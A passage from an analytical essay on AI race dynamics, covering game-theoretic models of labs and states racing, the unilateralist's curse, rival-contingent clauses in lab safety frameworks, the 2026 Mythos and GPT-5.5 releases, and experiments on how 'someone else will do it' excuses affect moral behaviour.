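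Every rival in the model is certain to race, but that doesn't always make a team reckless. If everyone's capability is public, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as e, the level of enmity between teams, takes full precautions and still wins. The leader cuts corners when a rival is closer than that. But at full enmity, the model treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster, which is hard to accept if the disaster is human extinction.

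### Rival states

Later models focus on the choice to race or hold back, and most are about the United States and China. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions used to argue for racing to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities). One is that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, know this, and care most about their own survival.

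They argue that these assumptions also make the race extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. It would probably have improved so fast that they had little time to learn to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

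Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* similarly challenges people who worry that China will win the AI race but not that AI will escape control. A two-year lead in cars or computers has never let a country rule the world. A short lead in AI would matter that much only if AI could rapidly improve itself, which is also when its makers would have the least chance to correct it. Someone could still believe that AI will improve very quickly and remain easy to control, but they would have to defend both beliefs and use the same assumptions about AI progress to judge the benefits of winning and the danger.

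Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore race if its rival is certain to race, but hold back if there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. That threshold is far lower than the 58% in the two-lab game because they make mutual restraint five times as good as racing alone.

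One of their own examples is less encouraging. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which the United States considers just as bad. A state that cares only about its survival will go ahead, even though its rival probably won't build it. So a fairly small chance that someone else would build it can be enough to make a state go ahead, if the state fears its rival as much as extinction.

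*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two states and revises the payoffs. At first, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for laws and treaties, and makes nuclear war more likely. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may be too small to dominate anyone, and rivals can steal the model or sabotage the project.

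Strictly speaking, racing still does at least as well as holding back in every case, though they say it is then no longer the dominant strategy. Both are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. From the table alone, a state therefore has no reason to hold back. Their case also depends on racing making the rival more likely to race. If a state knows that its rival would answer racing with racing, then on these figures it should hold back as long as this gives at least a 1 in 3 chance that the rival will hold back too.

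Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race whatever others do, because they think no such rival exists. Their approach is reasonable for a state that has time to influence its rival, but it doesn't address the situation that defenders of racing believe exists.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the state wins, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1. The other main quantities are the size of the leader's advantage, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain it is who will succeed, and how bad a catastrophe would be. The results fall into four "worlds". Both states pause in one, both race in another, and a third is an assurance game. In the fourth, the leader pauses while the state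 behind it races.

The appendix gives formulas for the boundaries between these worlds. Suppose two equally matched states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner. At the lower of the two plotted levels of uncertainty, each should pause if its rival pauses, as long as catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even if its rival is certain to race. At the higher level of uncertainty, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

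A state that is behind has less reason to pause. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states behave alike. With the lower uncertainty, the leader should pause, whatever its rival does, if catastrophe is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing state should race against a paused leader unless catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good.

Oddly, pausing in the model's formulas means developing slowly with full precautions, so a state that pauses against an equally matched racer still has an 18% chance of winning. The result for a rival that is certain to race depends on this. If a paused state could never win, then with a winner-takes-all prize it should always race against a racer, however bad a catastrophe would be. Racing would add no danger, because the rival's victory would carry the same 15% risk anyway. The model therefore supports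 competing very carefully better than it supports a moratorium, which is the paper's subject. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion about when states can cooperate in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, although the title suggests a more settled answer. If the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risk of haste, countries are more likely to speed up. If the perceived risk is larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their model assumes that one of the two countries will build AGI, so restraint means building it more carefully.

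### Labs that can watch each other

All these states make a single choice, whereas labs choose again every month and can speed up if a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that want only profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more capable company gets ahead of it, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Only racing is stable when that risk is low, only "pacing" is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. For evenly matched companies that are level with safety research, pacing means advancing no faster than that research does.

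Companies that cared nothing for the public could therefore slow down together without a government forcing them to. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research makes this easier, though even very fast research doesn't rule out a race. When the risk is high, a company should not always race even if its rival does, because its own lead would add to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Impatience for profits makes labs harder to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes that impatience from a lab's neglect of the harm it does to others and from its contest with its rivals, and only the contest depends on what somebody else would do.

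Secrecy makes pacing harder. In a variant of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, however, found that knowing more about rivals raised the risk. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams are already racing and use what they learn to decide how much safety to give up. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use such information to check that nobody has started racing.

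### How a belief in the race makes itself true

In the assurance game, a lab's best choice depends on what it believes its rival will do. In the first of the two-lab games it should race regardless, and in the third it should hold back regardless. Suppose A would hold back if it trusted B, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that B will hold back. Racing is then worth 37 to A and holding back is worth 35, so A races. B had intended to hold back, but now that A is racing, B gets 24 by racing and only 10 by holding back, so it races too. A then takes B's racing as proof that it was right to doubt B.

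A has learned only how B responds to a rival that races. It will never find out what B would have done if A had held back, and both labs end up with 24 instead of 60. The same thing can happen if A misjudges the danger and mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma, because it will then see no point in finding out what B intends.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that talk of an AI race may lead countries to race. When one country invests more to protect itself, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each round of spending looks like more evidence that the race is real. They also doubt that there is much to win, because a leader that speeds up often helps its rivals speed up too. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model in September 2024, which showed competitors that the approach worked and was worth pursuing. Four months later, the Chinese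 company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own.

A smaller gap between winning and losing can change a lab's best choice even when the danger is low. If winning the first two-lab game were worth 70 instead of 100, and losing were worth 50 instead of 20, then against a lab that held back, racing would be worth 56 and holding back 60. Against a lab that raced, racing would be worth 36 and holding back 40. Holding back would be best whatever the rival did, at the same 20% and 40% risks that produced the prisoner's dilemma.

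It therefore matters whether China is racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that nobody was yet in a race to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems and researchers still moved freely between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they co-wrote with others in October 2026, still held that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and advised the United States not to provoke a race. These are judgements about a rival government's intentions, and the same people made both. But an American lab that argues China is certain to race is also judging those intentions, and its argument requires confidence in the opposite conclusion.

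Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, distinguishes between two meanings of "race", a situation in which going fast is in each side's interest and people simply going fast. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace imagines chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are making a mistake, because the event isn't a chess tournament. Similarly, several cities might each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

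Grace's distinction matters because people use the race to excuse imposing large risks on everybody else and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both excuses assume that rivals have good reason to race. If rivals only mistakenly believe they do, someone might be able to change their minds.

How much this helps a lab depends on which game it is in. In the third game, a rival that races is making a mistake, and a lab that copied it would be making one too. In the assurance game, a rival that is racing gives a lab a selfish reason to race, even if the rival began by mistake. Grace's point is most useful in that game before the race starts, or while both sides can still stop together.

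In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully. But one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, because they would be more careful than Bob. Their good intentions don't make the ice any stronger.

### Whether the labs want to slow down

All of this assumes that the labs would prefer mutual restraint. One sceptic has argued that they may not, and that they have no collective-action problem to solve. He accepts that competition makes labs move faster. But he doubts that what is rational for the people who build AI is very different from what is rational for everyone, because they would bear a large share of the harm if it went wrong and get a large share of the benefit if it went well. Some pressures also slow the labs down. Politicians who impose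 export controls or regulations get the credit for acting, while the whole world loses out from slower progress.

In the two-lab game, this amounts to saying that 60 is too high a value for mutual restraint, because slower AI delays both cures and profits. If mutual restraint were worth only 30, then at risks of 20% and 40% both labs would prefer the 36 they get by racing, and neither would wish that they had both stopped. The replaceability argument would then be unnecessary, since a lab that prefers the race doesn't need to cite its rivals to justify racing.

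The sceptic is right that catastrophe is different from pollution. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma when the payoffs meet certain conditions. It notes that when actors split a fixed total of harm between them, each one's share shrinks as their number grows, so the temptation to cause the harm increases. Extinction can't be divided this way, because it would kill a lab's chief executive along with everyone else.

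But the executive's own death is a very small part of the harm, and the gains from winning are much more concentrated. As Grace wrote in TIME, it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft. Suppose the public values a safe outcome at 60, whichever lab wins. At the lower risks, the public gets 60 if neither lab races, 48 if one does and 36 if both do, so each lab that races makes the public worse off. A lab that races alone gets 80. Even if the labs agreed with one another about the pace, their interests could still conflict with everyone else's.

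The sceptic said that if labs wanted everyone to slow down and raced only because they had to, they would lobby for slower progress internationally while going as fast as they could in the meantime. As far as he knew, they weren't lobbying for this, which suggested that they didn't want a general slowdown.

Much of the earlier evidence supported his view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that OpenAI had opposed rules on copyrighted training material by saying they would hurt America in the race with China. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology trade group and a lobbyist who used the same race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Companies that wanted someone to slow them all down would be unlikely to use the race to argue for fewer rules.

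The events of 2026 make his prediction look worse. Fudenberg and Koh record that in September Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk soon supported the idea. So the leaders of four frontier labs publicly said they favoured something he expected them not to want. Not every developer agreed. Rendall and colleagues report that a month earlier Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

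A public statement costs much less than lobbying, and a lab can safely call for a slowdown it expects never to happen. Labs would give better evidence that they want one by spending money and political favours on rules that would bind them as tightly as their competitors. Even that could have another explanation, since critics have warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. A lack of lobbying wouldn't prove that labs are happy with the pace either, because if rules would help all of them, each has a reason to let the others pay for the campaign.

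The measures the labs ask for may be better evidence of the kind of race they are in than whether they ask for any. In an assurance game, a lab needs to know that its rivals are holding back, so it should want inspections and would have little need for penalties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would cheat even if it could see that everyone else was complying, so it should want a government that can punish every lab, including itself.

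## How the most optimistic developer can decide for everyone

Even if AI labs felt no rivalry and wanted only what was best for the world, one of them could still release a model that most of them thought too dangerous. This could happen if any lab could release the model alone and the labs judged the danger differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have brought rabbits in and had not, but the descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

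The name adapts the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. In the unilateralist's version, nobody is trying to profit. Each of N agents wants to perform an act only if it would do more good than harm, and the act has the same value whoever performs it. Each agent's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too high as too low and is independent of the other agents' errors. If the act is in fact harmful, there is some probability p that a given agent's error is large enough to make it look good. Then:

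- chance that one agent refrains = 1 − p
- chance that all N refrain = (1 − p)^N
- chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten labs and a 5% chance that each wrongly goes ahead, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. Adding more labs makes their average estimate more accurate, but it also makes the highest estimate more extreme, and the lab with that estimate decides what happens. If the act is good, this does no damage, because some lab will perform it even if several others are too cautious.

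### Expecting the act and joining in

The curse explains why "someone else will do it" is often a reasonable prediction. In the ten-lab example, each lab is 95% likely to refrain, yet there is a 37% chance that at least one of the other nine will go ahead. The replaceability argument treats that prediction as a reason to go ahead, but the model does not support this inference.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a blog post on the theory, explains why the prediction should make a lab more cautious. A lab's choice matters only if all the others hold back, which probably means they judged the release to be bad. Suppose each lab's judgement is right 75% of the time, and a release is as likely to be good as bad before anyone examines it. A lab that judges it good, and knows nothing else, should be 75% confident. If two other labs have judged it bad, its confidence should fall to 25%.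 If nine have, it should fall to about 1 in 6,600.

Careful bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high agents should set their threshold for acting when the values of possible acts vary as much as the agents' errors. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation.

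If every lab is so cautious that it never acts, however, their restraint no longer shows what they think. The blog post finds a stable middle course in which labs that judge a release good go ahead only some of the time. With 15 labs that are each right 75% of the time, those that judge a release good would go ahead about 15% of the time. At least one lab would then carry out a harmful release about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if each followed its own judgement. The labs would also miss a good release 18% of the time. A majority vote would get either kind wrong less than 2% of the time.

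The replaceability argument, by contrast, lowers the bar for release. Suppose each of the ten labs reasons that another will probably go first, and so accepts a release that it considers somewhat harmful. If errors follow a bell curve, lowering the bar by 0.8 of a standard deviation raises p from 5% to 20%, even though the labs' estimates of the danger haven't changed. The chance that at least one lab goes ahead is then 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

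For each lab, the chance that at least one of the other nine will release has risen from 37% to 87%. The prediction that someone else would release was probably false when the labs began to rely on it, and relying on it made it probably true. The average number of labs that release also rises, from 0.5 to 2 per case, which is worse if each release adds some danger of its own. If the labs respond by lowering the bar again by the same amount, each lab's chance of releasing, p, rises to about 48%, and a release by at least one of them is almost certain.

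The unilateralist's curse model doesn't cover the argument "better me than someone less careful", because in that argument the value of the act depends on who performs it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nevertheless uses the name "unilateralist's curse" for a race in which the developers most afraid of catastrophe go fastest, since they trust their rivals' safeguards less than their own. That could happen, but their mistake would be about each other, and they could make it even if they agreed completely on how dangerous an AI model was.

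### Safety rules that refer to rivals

Some labs have written versions of the lower bar into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Under another developer's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the marginal risk of a release is probably low if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards.

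This can be correct for a single release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models anyone can download, treats the added risk as minimal if a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. A commenter on the blog post *Marginal risk is BS* gave an extreme example in which each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The risk of catastrophe is then about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

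Every release changes the baseline for judging the next one. In the post's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month. No single company would consider its own increase large, but together they raise the risk by 10%. A company can also make any large increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with earlier ones can gradually normalise risks that nobody should tolerate.

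OpenAI's conditions require more than a comparison with rivals, and the condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this kind of drift. But each lab would apply that condition only to its own adjustment. If every lab had the same clause and promised only to stay a little safer than the rival it was responding to, the least careful lab would determine roughly how careful the others had to be.

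### Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 two labs made different decisions about models that looked similar. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, and from 7 April it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software.

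Anthropic also predicted that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to developers less committed to safety. The replaceability argument depends on this prediction, but Anthropic instead concluded from it that defenders needed a head start.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its paying subscribers sixteen days later. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) took the gap of only six weeks since GPT-5.4 as a sign of fierce competition. The UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos similarly capable of cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that, unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already generally available.

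This looks like an example of the curse, with one lab holding back and a more optimistic one deciding for both. But the two models were less alike than they first seemed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests and found that GPT-5.5 was close to an early version of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws. It was about seven months ahead of the trend, compared with two or three months for GPT-5.5.

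The labs' policies were also more alike than they appeared in headlines. OpenAI kept a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic had always said that wider access would depend on better safeguards, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as its restricted Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes risky questions to a weaker model. Anthropic said it released Fable 5 because these safeguards made it safe enough, so there is no good evidence that OpenAI had led it to lower its safety standard.

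It is also unclear whether either public release was a mistake, and the curse applies only to acts that do more harm than good. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics thought the fears about Mythos were exaggerated because GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's caution with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, after which society adjusted to much stronger models. But GPT-5.5 is weaker than Mythos, so the lack of a catastrophe after its release is poor evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released without safeguards.

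Anthropic's restraint did at least give defenders some time. Across 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, so some of the increase probably came from heavier spending on the search. Earlier models might also have found many of the same flaws. Even so, defenders could use the weeks before others caught up. A lab that considers only whether its rivals will eventually release something similar will overlook that benefit.

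### When the labs make the same mistake

The 40% figure assumes that the labs' errors are independent, but the labs hire each other's staff, read the same research and build their models in similar ways. The AI Security Institute's tests gave both Anthropic and OpenAI evidence about the same two models. If all ten labs always made the same judgement, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be 5%, the same as for a single lab.

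If labs tend to make the same mistakes, the unilateralist's curse is weaker, but agreement among them is also less reassuring. Suppose each of ten labs has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful release as safe and going ahead. If their errors are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead and about a 1 in 360,000 chance that a majority favours the release. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the release contains a danger all ten overlook, and that they otherwise err independently, with each lab's total error rate still 5%. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls to 28%, but the chance that a majority favours the release rises to just over 2%.

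A shared incentive can have the same effect as a shared mistake. A post on Willison's blog (2026) explains that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive. This gives all the labs a reason to judge a model safe enough to release. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the agents care only about the common good, and expect voting to reduce bias only if the agents' biases are at least partly independent.

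They also point out that the people able to perform an act may be unrepresentative, because some people who could have developed the ability chose not to, thinking the act a bad idea. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who had decided that frontier AI was too dangerous to build, as well as the billions of people the result would affect.

### Pooling judgements and deferring to the group

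Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in a situation like this should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's excess of harmful acts. For ten labs to be as safe together as one lab with a 5% error rate, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 0.5%.

The paper suggests several ways to comply. The agents can pool their evidence and reasoning, though people often still disagree after full discussion, and some evidence is itself dangerous to share. They can each set a higher threshold for acting, to allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic. Or they can keep their own beliefs and let somebody else decide, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because only one person's errors would then matter. The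 paper favors following existing laws, holding a majority vote or, if the agents cannot communicate, making an honest guess at how a vote would go.

Scientists have done something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they broadly agreed on guidelines.

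A closer equivalent for AI would be a common safety standard, so that a lab's own optimism mattered less. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose minimum thresholds for all frontier companies, partly to prevent a race to the bottom. They base the thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm, and the threshold for automated AI research on how fast AI is progressing. Labs could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold, but outsiders could check more easily.

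Deferring to a government works less well if it treats the labs differently. In June 2026 US export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, the update scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios found no explanation for the difference in treatment (*White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, 2026), and the White House did not comment. A rule that stops one lab leaves the decision to the others. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem arises between countries, because the most optimistic government can allow what all the others forbid.

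Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, doubted that individuals usually need to worry about the curse. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, because later stages are meant to catch any dangers. But he thought the curse was serious for unlikely disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three.

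### Dissenters, vetoes and the lab that stops alone

One objection to conformity is that the majority may be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues admit that he might not have leaked them if he had followed their principle. They reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have supported him.

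*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including social disapproval, lost promotions and sometimes prison, and that another rule favoring conformity would hold back progress in general. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have helped in periods when people were too deferential. This objection seems weaker for AI developers, because their investors and customers reward them for being first. One commenter on the post suggested thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally. That would at least preserve a dissenting researcher's doubts, even if the researcher could no longer act on them alone.

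The curse also applies when any one agent can block a good act. If an agreement to slow down needs all ten labs to sign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one will block it is again 40%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to a veto in the UN Security Council. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the same point about a single objector who can stop a group from going ahead.

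A lab that stops work by itself usually isn't another unilateralist, because other labs can carry on without it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's career illustrates the difference between starting a project and leaving one. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make a bomb possible, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, and by Bostrom and colleagues' account this set off the British project, which others then had to live with. He later left the Manhattan Project because he decided he had overestimated the German threat, but his colleagues were able to continue without him.

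A lab that stops while its rivals continue is in the same position as Rotblat when he left. It doesn't release anything on the others' behalf or stop them from releasing their own models, so the principle of conformity gives it no reason to continue just because most labs would.

A lab is in a different position when it is so far ahead that no other lab offers a substitute for its model. In April 2026 Anthropic was deciding for everyone, at least for a while, because no other lab had released a model as good at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic was too cautious, the public lost some months of a useful model. Anthropic could correct that mistake by releasing the model later, as it did with Fable 5, but it could not have taken back what attackers learned from a model released too soon.

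## Experiments on what the excuse does to behaviour and blame

Economists have tested whether real people do something similar to the ten imaginary labs that lowered their bar for release because another lab would probably go first. The economists offered people money to cause harm and varied whether somebody else would cause it anyway.

### Mice and money

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) gave 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video in which gas killed four mice. Of the 124 who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Any member could take €10, and if at least one did, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time and could not talk. In the groups, 58.6% of participants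 took the money, and all the mice in all 16 groups died.

The rule alone could have produced nearly all of the rise from 46% of the mice dying to 100%, so the rise doesn't measure the effect of the excuse. If people in groups had been as willing to kill as people alone, the chance that at least one of eight would do it would still have been 1 − 0.54^8, or about 99%. But the rule doesn't explain why more individuals took the money when eight lives were at stake instead of one, which should have made them more reluctant. Falk and colleagues estimate that 8.9% of people would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. At that rate, the mice would have died in about 53% of groups. On this estimate, which rests on assumptions about how people's scruples vary, the excuse accounts for almost half of the deaths.

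After choosing, group members estimated the chance that the other seven had all spared the mice, since only then would their own choice matter. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to have taken the money. Most of them greatly overestimated the chance. A quarter put it above 35%, but it was about 0.2%, judging by how often people took the money. The excuse was therefore stronger than most of them realised, and with accurate beliefs more of them would probably have chosen to kill the mice. Among those who were certain that their choice would change nothing, 17.9% still refused the money.

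They could have taken the money first and then reported whatever belief made that look acceptable. Falk and colleagues checked this in a follow-up experiment. On average, 87 onlookers with no stake in the decision made similar estimates.

In that follow-up, 241 people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% took the money. In groups of eight, where one member taking the money was enough to cancel the whole group's €120 donation, 58.3% took it, and none of the 15 groups donated anything. In a surprise second round, people deciding alone behaved much as before, but the share taking the money in groups rose to 70.8%.

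Another 240 people chose in turn, knowing what earlier members of their group had done. Of these, 72.1% took the money, but 145 of those 173 people did so after someone else had already destroyed the donation. The people who went first had no such excuse, and 43.3% of them took the money, about the same as people deciding alone. In the second round, 76.7% of them took it. Of the 17 who had held back the first time, 15 had learned that somebody after them took the money anyway. A lab that withholds a model and then sees a rival release a similar one may likewise conclude that holding back made no difference.

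The repeated rounds matter because of a dispute about an earlier experiment. In 2013 Falk and Szech found that 45.9% of people would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, compared with 75.9% in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the difference but attributed it to repetition, because people in the market had decided many times and people alone only once. That criticism doesn't apply to the later study, where people in both conditions initially chose once and repetition had almost no effect on those deciding alone.

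### A group that did what its members did not want

The mouse experiment comes close to reproducing in a laboratory what the aggregation critique describes. Falk and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten of the people who weighed consequences would have refused to kill eight mice for €10 if it had been up to them alone, and that the typical one would have wanted about €39 to do it. Yet most group members took the €10. By the participants' own values, the result was worth an average of €65 less per person than if they had all refused. This average is higher than the typical €39 because a minority cared a great deal about the mice.

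Using the same estimates, Falk and colleagues calculated where behaviour would settle once people had learned what to expect from each other. Groups of three have three possible stable outcomes, with 14%, 66% or 86% of people killing. Groups of eight have only one, in which almost everyone who weighs consequences kills. People with few scruples take the money first. That makes it less likely that anyone else's restraint will save the mice, so people with slightly stronger scruples take it too, and so on. A larger group is more likely to contain someone who starts this process. These are projections from a single round of choices, but behaviour in the second round of the charity experiment moved in the predicted direction.

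Falk and colleagues conclude that organisations wanting ethical behaviour should make individual members clearly responsible for outcomes.

### When a norm gets in the way

The excuse may work less well when everybody agrees that the act is wrong. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran experiments on how people behave when a rival may take any profitable deal they refuse on moral grounds, as happens in competitive markets. They compared selfish acts that a social norm condemns with selfish acts that no norm covers. The 2017 working paper of the same title reports that participants did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so in their place.

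The published version is more cautious, describing the data only as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

Later evidence supports that caution. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) set up markets of five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one market each trader could make one trade, and in another up to three, so anyone who abstained reduced the total number of trades. In a third, any trader could make all 15 available trades, so the others could make up for anyone who abstained.

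Early trades were profitable, but by the end a buyer and a seller had as little as 20 cents to share between them. In the two markets where abstaining made a difference, 16% and 32% of participants tried to trade for gains this small, compared with 83% in the market where it made no difference. Participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so the norm against it had survived in the third even though most people there had stopped following it.

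Ziegler and colleagues also checked whether a few unscrupulous traders were responsible. They filled some markets only with people whose scruples were close to average, and told them so, but trading was just as heavy. In other markets, they changed participants' expectations by showing them figures from an earlier session before one of the late trades. Some saw a session in which an average of 8.5 other traders had been active, while others saw one in which none had. Those who saw the busier session traded more. This is better evidence that the belief causes the behaviour than the correlation in the mouse experiment, because the experimenters changed the belief themselves.

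It isn't clear why a norm stopped the excuse in one set of experiments and not in the other. People in Ziegler and colleagues' markets could watch others break the norm, which may have made them less likely to follow it even though they still agreed with it. The mouse experiment doesn't settle the question, because nearly half of the people deciding alone were willing to kill a mouse, which suggests the norm was already weak.

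For AI developers, it therefore matters whether their colleagues disapprove of the work and whether they see those colleagues doing it anyway. Frontier labs pay well and are prestigious, so an engineer who joins one will probably meet little disapproval at work. The excuse should be most persuasive there if Bartling and Özdemir are right. Even when colleagues do disapprove, that might not be enough to stop people while the work visibly continues, if Ziegler and colleagues are right.

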